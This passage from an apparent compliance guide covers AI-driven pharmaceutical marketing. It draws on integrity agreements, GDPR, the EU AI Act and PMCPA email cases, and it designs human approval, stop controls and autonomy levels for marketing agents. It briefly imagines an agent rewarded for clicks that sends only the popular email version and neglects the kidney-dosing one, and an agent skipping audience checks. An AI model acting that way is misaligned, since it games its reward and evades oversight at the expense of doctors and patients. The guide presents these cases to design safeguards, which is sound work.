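The test was a poor guide to who had CSID, although QOL claimed it could "rule in or rule out" the condition. Other conditions can also produce a positive result, and about 30% of QOL's tests were positive. If ten of 1,000 tested patients had CSID and the test found all ten, 290 of the 300 positive results would lead to calls to doctors about patients who do not have the disease.

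This call list was built from patient signals and did not require AI. A targeting model trained on QOL's sales would probably have given a positive breath test a very high weight, because the company measured success in prescriptions rather than correct diagnoses. The government objected mainly to the free tests, which it treated as an illegal inducement. A reviewer of such a list therefore has to find out how the company got each signal, as well as whether the signal predicts sales.

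Some of the messages were also inaccurate. Slides at a 2019 sales training suggested telling health professionals that a patient with a positive test would not improve without Sucraid. A good material review might have removed that claim, but it would not have kept the test results from the sales force. Four former employees brought some of the allegations to the government as whistleblowers.

### What the QOL agreement requires

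HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with QOL and Cooper runs for five years. QOL had 120 days from the start of the agreement to adopt written policies on how it develops, implements and reviews call plans for its sales representatives, including any hired through a contractor.

A separate clause covers free samples, coupons and vouchers. QOL must review the grounds on which doctors in particular specialties may receive them, and must separately review samples distributed by sales representatives, by its medical information staff and through other channels. Specialty matters because a company will struggle to explain why it gave free samples to doctors who have hardly any patients the drug is approved to treat.

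AstraZeneca had to go further under an earlier agreement, which Law Insider's *Field Force Monitoring and Review Efforts* reprints in part. Its computer system had to prevent the delivery of samples to doctors in any specialty that the company had identified as unlikely to prescribe the product for an approved use. This block works even when everyone is in a hurry, but it depends on the company classifying specialties honestly and on the database listing each doctor under the right one.

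The QOL agreement sets weaker requirements for call plans than for other activities. Compliance staff must help review and approve the annual plan for speaker programmes, in which the company pays health professionals to give talks. Qualified staff, such as regulatory, medical or legal personnel, must review promotional material. The call-plan clause does not specify who must do the review or require it before representatives start using the plan, so QOL could probably comply by reviewing plans already in use.

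The agreement compensates for this by requiring QOL to hire an independent review organisation to carry out the two kinds of review set out in Appendix B.

In the systems review, the organisation examines QOL's policies and procedures, including those for call plans, samples and sales pay, then reports weaknesses and recommends improvements. The review is done for the first and fourth years, and for any other year in which QOL materially changes the relevant systems. Replacing a spreadsheet with a targeting model would very likely count as a material change. It is less clear whether monthly retraining of the same model would count, because the list can change a great deal while the written policy stays the same.

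For the annual transactions review, QOL provides its call plans, the approved uses of each product, and details of any reviews it has made and any resulting changes. For each call plan, the organisation selects 40 of the listed health professionals and institutions and compares them with the criteria QOL used in its own review, such as medical specialty. It notes any that do not meet the criteria and any case where QOL appears not to have followed its criteria or policies.

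This design is sensible, but the organisation tests the list against QOL's own criteria. If a company's criterion were "has a patient with a positive breath test", all 40 names could pass. The reviewers have the approved uses and can report a bad criterion as a weakness in the system, but they would have to look beyond the comparison of names to find it.

The other limit is the sample size. If a share *p* of the names on a long list is wrong, a random sample of *n* names contains at least one wrong name with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 40 names, that is 87% if one name in 20 is wrong, but only 33% if one in 100 is. A reviewer who checks the sample is therefore likely to notice a whole specialty that should not be on the list, but can easily miss scattered mistakes.

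QOL must also send monitors to spend at least ten full days a year with sales representatives, watching every meeting, and it must review the representatives' call notes and emails. These checks can reveal visits to doctors who were not on the plan, which a review of the plan cannot.

The newest example is HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with Veloxis Pharmaceuticals, from August 2026. HHS OIG's *Veloxis Pharmaceuticals Agrees to Pay Over $46M* (2026) reports that the company will pay more than $46 million over alleged kickbacks for a kidney transplant drug. The agreement's call-plan clause covers sales representatives and all other field staff who deal with health professionals. The yearly sample rises to 50 names per plan. The independent reviewers must describe the criteria Veloxis used to include or exclude types of health professional, and list every mismatch they find.

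Reviewers who use generative AI must disclose this, explain how they used it and certify that they verified the review's accuracy. The call-plan clause does not mention AI, so the requirement to check AI output expressly covers only the people who audit the list, not those who made it.

### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects doctors as well as patients, because a doctor's name, work address and prescribing record are personal data. Article 21 gives everyone the right to object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing. If a doctor objects, the company has to stop using their data for this purpose, and cannot argue that its commercial interest outweighs the objection.

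The right to object also covers profiling for direct marketing. If a neurologist writes to ask the company to stop marketing to her, it has to stop the model from scoring her for representatives' visits as well as block her address in the email tool. If she only clicks "unsubscribe", the company may reasonably conclude that she is objecting just to emails. The company should keep only enough information to recognise her when it next buys data, and a professional registration number is safer for this than a name. Many EU countries also require consent before the first promotional email.

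Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The usual examples are automatically refusing credit or rejecting a job application. This right might seem to require that a person approve the list.

Ordinary targeting probably falls outside it because of the second condition. Whether a neurologist gets an email about a tablet makes very little difference to the neurologist. The patient may have much more at stake, but the decision concerns the doctor, who must still judge whether to prescribe. A company that used a model to decide which doctors to pay for speaking would have a weaker case for being outside it, since the decision could affect the doctors' income.

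A company should not rely on the other possible defence, that a representative makes the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. A representative who visits whoever the system ranks first is in much the same position as that lender.

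The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft of the member states' first compromise text had dropped the change. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated February 20, was a negotiating document, not law, so a company should check the outcome. The outcome makes little difference to ordinary targeting, because Article 22 probably does not cover it even in the stricter form. The UK relaxed its version of the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept the right to object to direct marketing.

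The EU AI Act contains a more direct duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the European Commission's web page for its 2026 draft guidelines. The listed areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Promoting medicines to doctors is not a listed use, so Article 14 probably does not apply to a model that only ranks doctors.

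A system that falls under one of the use cases listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. A targeting model profiles doctors, but profiling alone does not bring it under one of those use cases.

Sales software could qualify as high-risk in one way, because Annex III covers AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. A call-planning system that gives the best doctors to the representatives with the best record might therefore qualify. The oversight would exist to protect the representatives, though it could also improve the list. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

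### A worked review of 2,000 doctors

Suppose an AI agent proposes a list of 2,000 doctors in Germany to contact about Tamrivex. The law does not prescribe a procedure for approving the list, so the company has to design one. The yearly test in the QOL agreement is a useful starting point. The main change is to run it before anyone contacts a doctor.

The reviewer should not work for the brand or sales team, whose bonuses may depend on the size of the list. Cephalon's agreement, also in the Law Insider collection, similarly barred people from observing sales visits if they came from marketing or field sales, or from within three levels of the representative's reporting line.

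The reviewer starts with the model's inputs. One is a laboratory file that lists drug tests by doctor, and nobody can produce a contract that allows its use for marketing. The reviewer rejects the whole list, because the file also changed the rankings of doctors who do not appear in it, and deleting only those who do would not fix that. The analyst removes the file, retrains the model and produces a new list, again with 2,000 names.

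Next comes a summary by specialty, which takes one page and catches the largest errors.

| Specialty on record | Proposed | Decision | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult neurology | 1,240 | Keep | 1,240 |
| General practice | 260 | Keep, and inspect more closely | 260 |
| Paediatric neurology | 210 | Exclude: approved for adults only | 0 |
| Psychiatry | 140 | Exclude, unless the doctor treats adults with epilepsy | 0 |
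| Pain medicine | 90 | Exclude: no approved use | 0 |
| Unknown | 60 | Hold until someone finds the specialty | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 1,500 |

The reviewer compares these numbers with the previous list, which had only 15 psychiatrists. The number rose to 140 because the data supplier has begun to count prescriptions for bipolar disorder. Unless the analyst corrects this, the psychiatrists will be on the list again next month.

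The company then checks the registration numbers of the remaining 1,500 doctors against its record of objections. It removes the 45 matches, which leaves 1,455 doctors.

The reviewer then reads individual rows: 50 drawn at random, the 25 with the highest scores, 25 for general practitioners, and 20 for adult neurologists who scored just below the cutoff. The neurologists may show whom the model overlooks. For each doctor, the reviewer needs to see the specialty, the workplace, the data that contributed most to the score and the number of planned visits. At least the specialty and workplace should come from a source other than the model's database, such as a hospital website, so that the reviewer can catch errors in the database.

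In the random draw, two "adult neurologists" turn out to work at children's hospitals. Removing only those two rows could leave similar errors in the list, so the analyst searches the whole list by workplace and removes all 41 such doctors, including those two. Of the remaining 1,414, 380 have not given permission for promotional emails. They stay on the call plan, but the email tool receives only the other 1,034.

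Checking 50 random rows cannot show that a list has no errors. If 15 of the 1,455 names had been wrong, the sample would have had about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Raising this to 95% would have taken about 260 rows. For most campaigns, it is a better use of time to check every doctor's specialty and workplace with software, and to use the random rows to look for mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

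The reviewer should know the grounds for refusal before opening the list, because it is much harder to invent them when a sales director is waiting. For this list, they could be:

- The company cannot show where a patient signal came from, or that it may use the signal for marketing.
- A specialty with no approved use is on the list, and nobody has written down a reason for including it.
- The company has not compared the list with an up-to-date record of objections.
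- The random rows contain an error whose cause nobody has found.
- The analyst cannot explain a large change since the previous list.
- The campaign carries safety information, and the list leaves out doctors who prescribe the drug.

The approval should name the version of the list and the date, and state what may change without a new review. A next-best-action system can reasonably reorder the 1,414 approved doctors every night. But if it can also add doctors, the company may be using a list by the end of the week that the reviewer did not approve.

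## Approving the launch: the last check before a campaign goes out

The company in the Tamrivex example now has an email that a pharmacist certified for the UK and a list of doctors in Germany that a reviewer approved. Both approvals are sound, but if a campaign manager sends the email to that list, 1,034 doctors in Germany will get British product information and the address of the British scheme for reporting side effects.

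A launch combines content, recipients, country, consent, channel and date. Even if somebody has approved each part, any of the fifteen possible pairs can be mismatched.

Content can go to the wrong readers. Vir Health, which trades as Numan, emailed its customers about paroxetine, a prescription-only medicine. According to the MHRA's *Promotion of paroxetine by Vir Health Ltd trading as Numan* (2023), the regulator upheld a complaint, mainly because nobody had formally assessed the drug for the uses in the email. But the company also agreed to stop emailing these customers about any specific prescription-only medicine.

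Content can also appear in the wrong place. Ipsen and Accord both had material in an email newsletter from a professional network for doctors. Companies may promote medicines to doctors, but the PMCPA ruled in *CASE/0748/09/25* and *CASE/0833/12/25* that both companies had disguised their promotion.

### Novartis and the meaning of "Europe"

In 2023 an overseas affiliate of Novartis wanted to promote Pluvicto, a radioactive medicine for advanced prostate cancer, to doctors in the European Union. It hired a medical publisher that emails doctors registered on its site. The order had to state where the doctors practised, and an employee wrote "Europe".

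Both Novartis and the publisher used that word for the 33 countries, including the UK, in the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), a trade body. The publisher did not question the order and sent the email on December 8, 2023. The PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3860/12/23* reports that 44 people in the UK opened it. A London doctor complained the next day.

Novartis required its global staff to get local approval in every country where they intended to use promotional material. This safeguard depended on staff knowing which countries the email would reach. They thought it was going only to the EU and didn't know that UK doctors were on the list, so they never asked the UK team to approve it.

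The affiliate had approved the email for the EU, where Pluvicto's approval covers only cancer that is progressing, and only in combination with hormone-lowering treatment. The UK approval has neither limit. The email also lacked the UK price and, at the first mention of the name, the black triangle that marks a medicine under additional monitoring. It called Pluvicto "novel" about six weeks too late. Novartis accepted that it could not use the word in the UK after October 25, 2023, a year after it began promoting the medicine there.

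The Panel found breaches of nine clauses, including those on disguised promotion, UK prescribing information and high standards. No UK signatory had certified the email, but the PMCPA had not asked Novartis to respond on Clause 8.1, the certification rule.

Novartis blamed human error by one employee who had not followed its policies. It also argued that patients were safe, because the EU approval was narrower than the UK one and the few UK specialists who could prescribe Pluvicto would know the UK terms. The Panel replied that the risk was "entirely foreseeable". Novartis's own definition of Europe was wider than the EU, and its guidance and training should have explained the difference. The Panel also noted that it had not received the data showing who was meant to get the email when it was approved. A company that keeps this information with the approval can at least show whom it meant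 to reach.

The same wrong word affected a second mailing. On November 21, 2023 the publisher had emailed doctors about a cancer conference, with a link to a web page, which 60 people in the UK visited. The page combined the publisher's conference video with a Novartis video and advertisements for Pluvicto. In the PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3861/12/23*, the Panel found that Novartis had also breached Clause 2 by bringing discredit on the industry, a ruling it reserves for particular censure.

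The Panel based this on the EU product information, the broad audience and the failures of internal control taken together. Novartis had approved its video and advertisements individually but had not reviewed the layout of the page. The contract did not make clear which parts Novartis had paid for or controlled. Correcting "Europe" would have kept the page away from UK doctors, but the page would still have gone out without approval. In the December case, the Panel found no breach of Clause 2, partly because the complaint was narrower, so the difference between the rulings does not only reflect how badly Novartis behaved.

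### Pierre Fabre and the outdated order

Pierre Fabre's staff gave the right instruction, and UK doctors still got the email. In October 2023 its European parent company ordered an email from a publisher about new breast cancer guidelines. The email promoted Nerlynx, a breast cancer drug, and the order included UK doctors in the audience. The PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/0304/10/24* gives the sequence that followed:

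- On June 12, 2024 the parent company approved the email to the standard of the European code.
- On June 24 it told the publisher to remove the UK. The publisher confirmed this the same day and updated its internal portal, where it keeps targeting information.
- On June 26 the publisher confirmed again that the audience would not include the UK.
- On July 3 a member of the publisher's staff built the mailing list from the old order, without checking the portal. The email went to 3,710 doctors, 887 of them in the UK.
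- On August 29, after a request for the campaign's statistics, the publisher noticed the mistake. It told Pierre Fabre on September 2.

Pierre Fabre reported itself to the PMCPA. The Panel found breaches of eight clauses, including Clause 8.1 for failing to certify the email for the UK. The email had no prescribing information and no statement on reporting side effects. It advertised a 51% reduction in the risk of recurrence in large type. The underlying figures were in a small footnote, where 95.3% of patients were free of invasive disease with Nerlynx and 90.8% with placebo, a difference of 4.5 percentage points.

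The company accepted these breaches but said that the publisher had badly let it down. The Panel agreed and found no breach of Clause 2. The other breaches stood because the ABPI Code makes a company responsible for what its contractors do, even when they act against its instructions.

Pierre Fabre also admitted that its parent company had never updated the written order. It reminded its staff to update written orders in future, and the publisher began checking the audience at the point of sending. The publisher's check is the more useful remedy, because two emails and a portal entry all showed the correct audience, but the software sent the message to the list someone had loaded into it.

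### What an agent could do with the same instructions

Both errors were human. A Novartis employee wrote the wrong word, and someone at Pierre Fabre's publisher used the wrong document. Neither report mentions AI.

An agent told to email oncologists in "Europe" would have to decide which countries that meant. If it used Novartis's own definition, it would include the UK, as the publisher did. It could apply that definition to every medicine the company promotes. With 30 campaigns and 700 UK doctors on each list, it could send 21,000 uncertified emails in an afternoon. If it also ranked doctors by their response, the UK doctors who opened the first email would be among the first to get another.

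Speed also removes chances to notice a mistake. Pierre Fabre's publisher had nine days between confirming the removal of the UK and sending the email. An agent with access to the order and the email tool might need only a minute. Even if it could also read the portal, it might follow the signed order.

Software can check the country of all 3,710 recipients against the approvals on file in seconds, every time, which few people would do by hand. The company has to make that check a condition of sending, so that an agent cannot skip it.

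### Consent to promotional email

Under Clause 15.5 of the ABPI Code, a company needs a recipient's prior permission to send promotional email. Each email must also explain how to unsubscribe.

Companies often rely on consent that another organisation has collected. Merck Serono paid a publisher to email UK health professionals about Bavencio, a bladder cancer drug. Because of data protection law, the publisher did not give Merck its list of 5,435 UK users with a suitable interest. Merck relied on a contract term stating that the publisher had obtained lawful consent. In the PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3866/12/23*, the Panel found no breach of Clause 15.5, but only because the complainant had not alleged a lack of consent. The ruling therefore does not establish that a contract term is enough. A company in Merck's position could ask the publisher to show when each person in a random sample of recipients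 agreed, and to what wording.

The wording matters because data protection law has become stricter about treating silence as consent. Before that change, in a case about Amdipharm Mercury, the PMCPA (2013) accepted that a doctor had given permission by registering on a website and not unsubscribing. Nelsons' *Monetise Media Limited Fined £85,000 For Unsolicited Marketing Messages*, a law firm's account of a case outside medicine, reports that the UK's data protection regulator rejected consent from people whom marketers had opted in automatically or with very broad wording. The UK rule also applies to anyone who *instigates* unsolicited marketing emails, so paying a publisher to send them may not protect a drug company. Monetise Media denied instigating its affiliates' emails, and appealed.

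Emails sent outside the campaign tool are a separate risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Britannia asked its representatives to share a magazine with customers who had consented. At least one representative emailed it without asking permission, and the PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3344/5/20* records a breach. In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) prosecuted Thérapie Clinic, which it had already warned, after an employee manually emailed a client who had not consented. The email had no way to opt out because the clinic's usual system had not generated it, according to the DPC's *Case Studies Electronic Direct Marketing*. An AI agent with access to a representative's mailbox could make the same mistakes many times a day, so the consent check has to cover every account the agent can send from.

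Permission to email doctors doesn't cover an unlimited number of emails. The publisher had promised Merck 1,090 clicks and adjusted the frequency of the emails to reach that number. It allowed each doctor to get each of four different emails once every 16 days, or an average of one email every four days. Merck said it had not taken part in this decision or known about it, and pointed out that only 0.03% of recipients had unsubscribed.

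The Panel ruled that Merck could not delegate responsibility for the frequency and found a breach of Clause 16.3, which requires restraint. It also found that the emails disguised their promotional purpose. The unsubscribe rate was weak evidence, since the complainant was irritated but did not want to lose the publisher's medical news. A next-best-action system that is rewarded for clicks can produce the same result. The limit has to apply to all promotional emails a doctor gets, because the publisher's rule would have allowed one every two days if there had been eight emails instead of four.

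### A launch procedure

The PMCPA decided the Novartis, Pierre Fabre and Merck cases under the 2021 Code. The 2024 Code keeps the rules on certification, consent, disguised promotion and frequency, and the PMCPA expects to do the main work on any update in 2027. None of these rules sets out how to approve a launch, but the cases are a good guide to what an approval procedure has to catch.

The last check starts with a preview that counts the people about to receive the message, by country and specialty. The count must come from the tool that will send the message. In the Pierre Fabre case, a preview from the portal would have shown no UK doctors, while one from the email tool would have shown 887.

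A preview of the December Pluvicto email could have looked like this. The counts and the approvals in each country are invented. Novartis wanted to reach specialists in oncology and nuclear medicine, and also urologists in Germany.

| Country | Oncology | Nuclear medicine | Urology | Total | Local approval of this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 900 | 140 | 760 | 1,800 | Yes |
| France | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,100 | Yes |
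| Italy | 850 | 90 | 0 | 940 | Yes |
| Spain | 700 | 60 | 0 | 760 | Yes |
| Other EU countries | 1,150 | 110 | 0 | 1,260 | Yes |
| UK | 610 | 50 | 0 | 660 | **None** |
| Switzerland | 130 | 20 | 0 | 150 | **None** |
| Norway | 80 | 10 | 0 | 90 | **None** |
| Total | 5,420 | 580 | 760 | 6,760 | |

An approver who knew that the campaign was for the EU would have noticed the problem in the UK row, though not in the total of 6,760. Checking the last column does not require that knowledge. Software can refuse to send to any country without an approval on file, which would have held back 900 emails here even if everyone involved had misunderstood "Europe". It should also hold back emails to doctors whose country is unknown.

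Next, the software checks that the email is the one the signatory certified. At certification it computes a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. It computes the fingerprint again just before sending and stops if the two differ. For an email that greets each doctor by name, it compares the fingerprint of the template before adding the names. It also checks that the certificate has not expired and that the product information has not changed since the signatory examined the email.

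The tool then sends the email to a small first batch. If Pierre Fabre's publisher had started with 100 doctors drawn at random, about 24 would have been in the UK. A report by country that afternoon would have shown the mistake before the other 863 UK doctors got the email. The draw must be random, because an agent that starts with the doctors most likely to respond, or with one time zone, may reach only one country in the first batch. Even a random batch can miss rare errors. It also cannot replace the preview, since the 24 UK doctors would already have received an uncertified email.

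A stop control has to work on everything still waiting to go out, including emails in a publisher's queue, and on advertisements already on the publisher's pages. It should cut off the agent's access to the sending accounts, because an instruction to stop may reach the agent after it has handed the emails to another system. Anyone on the campaign or in medical or legal review should be able to use the control without asking permission. Restarting should require a new launch approval. The contract with a publisher should name a person who can stop a mailing at any hour. The company should test the control on the first batch.

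Once the campaign is running, some changes need approval before they take effect:

| Change after launch | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Text, images, subject line or sender's name | Content reviewer, then launch |
| New country | Content reviewer for that country, list reviewer, then launch |
| New specialty or source of data | List reviewer, then launch |
| New publisher, channel or web page | Content reviewer, who sees the material in place, then launch |
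| New safety warning or product information | Stop at once; content reviewer, then launch |
| More frequent contact than the approved limit | Launch |
| Removal of a country or specialty | Launch, with a new preview |
| Removal of a doctor who objects | None; software does it immediately |
| Different hour or order within the approved limits | None |

Removing a country is worth approving, even though it only makes the campaign smaller. Pierre Fabre's publisher agreed to this kind of change and then did not carry it out.

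Most of these checks compare one record with another, so software should make them for every recipient. It should check the country against the approval, the file against the certificate, the address against records of consent and objections, and the number of emails against the limit. Repeating these checks by hand will add little and delay the launch.

Reviewers should spend their time on questions that can't be answered from the records. They have to judge whether a doctor who sees "Clinical Update" as the sender will realise that the email is an advertisement, and whether a company's video looks like part of the publisher's article beside it. They also have to decide what to do after a mistake. Novartis considered sending the UK doctors an apology but decided against it because that would draw attention to the email again, a decision it called finely balanced. Pierre Fabre looked at six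 enquiries it had received about Nerlynx, saw no sign of confusion and did not contact anyone. Six enquiries are weak evidence, because a doctor whom the email had misled about side effects might not have known there was anything to ask.

For each launch, the company should keep the preview, the final list and the name of the person who approved it. The ABPI Code already requires companies to keep a record of the recipients, the method and the date of first use for at least three years after the material was last used. An agent that picks recipients one at a time must add each one to that record as it sends the material.

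## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

An agent that picks recipients one at a time makes hundreds of small decisions after a launch, and nobody can review each one as carefully as the launch itself. So the company has to decide in advance which ones the agent may make alone.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

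In an invented example, a company sells a heart-failure tablet, and a trial has shown that one dose a day works as well as two. The regulator has added the once-daily dose to the product information, so promoting it is not off-label. The company wants to email 1,200 cardiologists in the UK about it. A signatory has certified three versions of the email, one about convenience, one about the trial results and one about the lower dose for patients with weak kidneys.

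| Level and user's role | How the email goes out | What the campaign manager can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The manager plans the campaign, picks the cardiologists and sends the email. The agent summarises the trial and suggests leaving out doctors who got another email this week. | Everything; the agent acts on no suggestion until the manager accepts it |
| 2. Collaborator | The two divide the work. The agent builds the list while the manager chooses the versions. | Edit the plan, or take over the list after noticing children's heart specialists on it |
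| 3. Consultant | The agent plans three waves of emails and asks which kinds of cardiologist matter most. | Comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but perhaps not edit the list directly |
| 4. Approver | The agent picks the recipients, versions and hour, then asks before sending, because the manager listed sending as an action that needs approval. | Say yes or no at the points listed in advance |
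| 5. Observer | The agent finds the trial result, picks the recipients, sends the email and follows up with doctors who opened it. | Read the log, or switch the agent off completely |

At level 5, a manager who spots one wrong hospital in the log can protect the doctors there only by shutting down everything the agent is doing. Level 4 has a less obvious weakness, which is that the agent may send follow-up emails without asking if the manager listed the first email as needing approval but forgot the follow-ups. The duty to certify the text is the same at every level.

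Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 ideal for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. The dosing email involves both kinds of decision. Sending it to the wrong specialty could harm patients, but sending it at ten instead of eleven hardly matters. A company should therefore set the level for each decision rather than for the agent as a whole.

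*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' scale and requires stricter governance at the higher levels. A contract that specifies a level should also name the scale, because an older one by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside it, uses some of the same words differently. In the older scale, the "consultant" is the AI, at level 2, and acts only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the user, at level 3, and the agent leads. Feng and colleagues' "user" can also be another AI agent, so a product's "approver" is not necessarily human.

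The scale also doesn't specify how much a single approval can cover. A manager could be an approver at level 4 whether they approve 1,200 emails one by one or all with one click.

### Five forms of approval

The strictest form is approval of *each action*. Before each email goes out, a person sees it, its recipient and the agent's reason for choosing that doctor. A mistaken approval releases only that email. This works well for catching errors that show up in a single case, particularly to someone who knows the doctor. A representative may know that a cardiologist retired last month or complained about the last email. *Pharma's New Marketing Imperative*, from Artefact, describes Sanofi's next-best-action system, Turing, as working this way. Turing puts a weekly list of suggestions into the CRM, and the representative accepts or dismisses each one. The reasons for dismissals go back into the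 system. Approving emails one at a time hides patterns across them, because each of 1,200 emails can look reasonable even if the list leaves out every cardiologist in Wales.

When a person approves *each batch*, they see a preview like the one used at launch, the version each group will get, and a selection of individual rows. They can easily spot a wrong country or specialty in the counts, but probably not a few wrong names among hundreds. After approving, they can still stop messages in the queue but cannot recall those already sent. As with a target list, new names must not be added to the batch after approval.

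A company can instead approve *the rules the agent must follow*. The manager reviews only the conditions: the agent may send these three certified versions to doctors on version 4 of the approved list, at most one email to each doctor every 14 days, on weekdays only, until March 31. The agent then sends each email without anyone seeing it first. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, the Singapore government body that regulates media and promotes digital industry, describes a payroll system with strict rules of this kind. Before each monthly run, the human resources director of a company called Terminal 3 issues the agent a digital credential. It states which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay out, and hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

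Rules work only for errors that somebody can foresee and put into numbers, such as too many emails or an expired certificate. Suppose the agent is rewarded for clicks and learns that doctors like the email about convenience. It sends that version to everyone and never sends the one about weak kidneys. The agent has broken no rule, and every text is accurate, but the doctors never get the message that mattered most for some of their patients.

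Under approval of *exceptions only*, a person reviews the unusual cases and the ordinary ones go ahead without review. *How pharma companies build agent-enabled commercial models with AWS* (Walton, Mansfield and Jorgenson, 2026) describes a product from the consulting firm PwC in which agents check promotional content and route exceptions to human reviewers. This form suits errors that leave a visible sign, such as a missing specialty or two records that disagree. The reviewer can stop only the emails that the software flags. If 30 of the 1,200 emails are wrong and the software flags 60, including 20 of the wrong ones, ten wrong emails still go out even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

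Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably identify which of its actions are consequential. An agent that has mistaken a children's hospital for a general one, for example, has no reason to flag the email. Where possible, fixed rules or a separate system should flag the exceptions, rather than the agent itself.

The loosest form is *a sample checked afterwards*. Each week the person sees perhaps 50 of the emails already sent, with the agent's reasons. It is too late to stop those emails, so the person can only correct the system for future ones. Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, uses this form for the 60% of its internal IT requests that are low in severity and fully reversible, such as password resets, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. An agent handles these requests, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. The form is riskier for emails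 about medicines, because a wrong dose in an email may affect a patient before a reviewer finds the error.

A campaign can use several forms of approval at once. The manager might approve the cardiologists as a batch, set rules for timing, and check a sample afterwards to see whether the agent is underusing one of the versions.

### Choosing between them

Legal duties should be considered first because they rule out some options. Where a code requires a signatory to examine the final text, as in the UK, looser approval isn't justified, however much time it would save.

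For everything else, Dayos asked three questions about each type of request before its agent went live: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent acts alone on the least serious requests, needs an engineer's approval for the middle group, and does not handle the most serious 10%. Promotion also needs a category of actions that the agent does not take, such as lifting a doctor's objection to marketing, which it should not do even with the sales team's approval.

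Severity in this field means harm to patients first, then to the rights of doctors and patients, then to the company. It is easy to overestimate how reversible an action is. A company cannot unsend an email, even if it apologises for it, and IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need a human checkpoint, along with making payments and permanently deleting data. IMDA does not require separate approval for each message, and its advice can reasonably be read as allowing one approval for a whole batch if the approver can see what is in it.

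The number of people reached depends on how quickly the agent works and how long a mistake goes unnoticed:

people reached = emails per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

Limiting how fast the agent can send emails can make a looser form of approval acceptable, at least for mistakes that a daily check would find. At 200 emails an hour, a mistake that takes six hours to notice reaches all 1,200 cardiologists. If the sending system allows only 50 a day and someone checks every morning, the mistake reaches about 50.

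A company's first campaign in a country, its first use of a data source and the first month of a new agent need a tighter form of approval, because they produce errors that nobody has thought to write a rule against. After several campaigns, the company can move some decisions from batch approval to rules if reviewers now rarely refuse them and separate checks confirm that the reviewers were not missing errors.

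The last criterion is whether the limit can be written as a rule that software can check. "No more than one email in 14 days" is such a rule, but a person needs to look at the actual case when a decision depends on "not misleading", because software can't check that.

Applied to common decisions in promotion, the criteria give roughly this result:

| Decision | Form of approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
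| Text of a promotional email in the UK | Each item, by a signatory | The code requires it, and no rule can fully define "misleading" |
| New target list | Each batch | Large errors show up in the counts, and a bad list affects every later contact |
| Doctors whom the model wants to add | Each batch, weekly | Small additions can gradually change who is on the list |
| First sending of a campaign | Each batch | Nobody can recall the emails, and hundreds of doctors get them |
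| Which certified version a doctor gets | Rules, then a sample afterwards | A person has examined every text, but the agent may neglect one |
| Hour and order of sending | Rules | Mistakes do little harm, and the limits are easy to state |
| Visit suggested to a representative | Each action, by the representative | The representative knows the doctor and has to make the visit anyway |
| Email set off by a patient's test result | Each new trigger before use, then rules | The problem usually lies in the source of the data, which a single email does not show |
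| Newly written answer to a doctor's question about the drug | Each action, by a qualified person | The text is new and may affect a particular patient |
| Sorting of doctors' replies | Exceptions only | Most are routine, but a person must see possible side effects and anything unclear |
| Labels on old call notes | A sample afterwards | Staff can correct them before the next scoring |
| Stopping a campaign after a safety warning | None | Waiting for approval would do the harm |

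A company with a good record might reasonably loosen some of these approval requirements. The weekly additions are the hardest to decide. If software can confirm each doctor's specialty and workplace from an independent source, rules may be enough without human approval.

### The dispute over the loop

Vendors disagree, at least in their slogans, about how much of this a person should decide. In *Humans Must Be in the Loop, Not on the Loop*, Derek Choy argued that people who are only on the loop oversee decisions "without influence". Choy, then chief product officer of Aktana, which sells next-best-action software, gave two reasons for keeping people in the loop. The first was that generative AI makes plausible errors that need continuous human correction. The second was that sales teams resisted Aktana's recommendations when the company first introduced them, because they feared losing control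 and did not understand the advice.

The first reason is sound up to a point, but it assumes that people notice plausible errors. The second is about adoption, and although representatives may well use software more if they can overrule it, that does not show that they overrule the right suggestions. Aktana also had a commercial reason to emphasise the second reason, because it sells advice for representatives and needs customers who employ representatives and want them to follow the advice.

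Choy's definition also understates how much influence a supervisor has. Someone who wrote the agent's rules, can pause it and can remove a hospital from the queue has plenty, even without seeing each email. The definition fits level 5 much better, because the only control there is the off switch.

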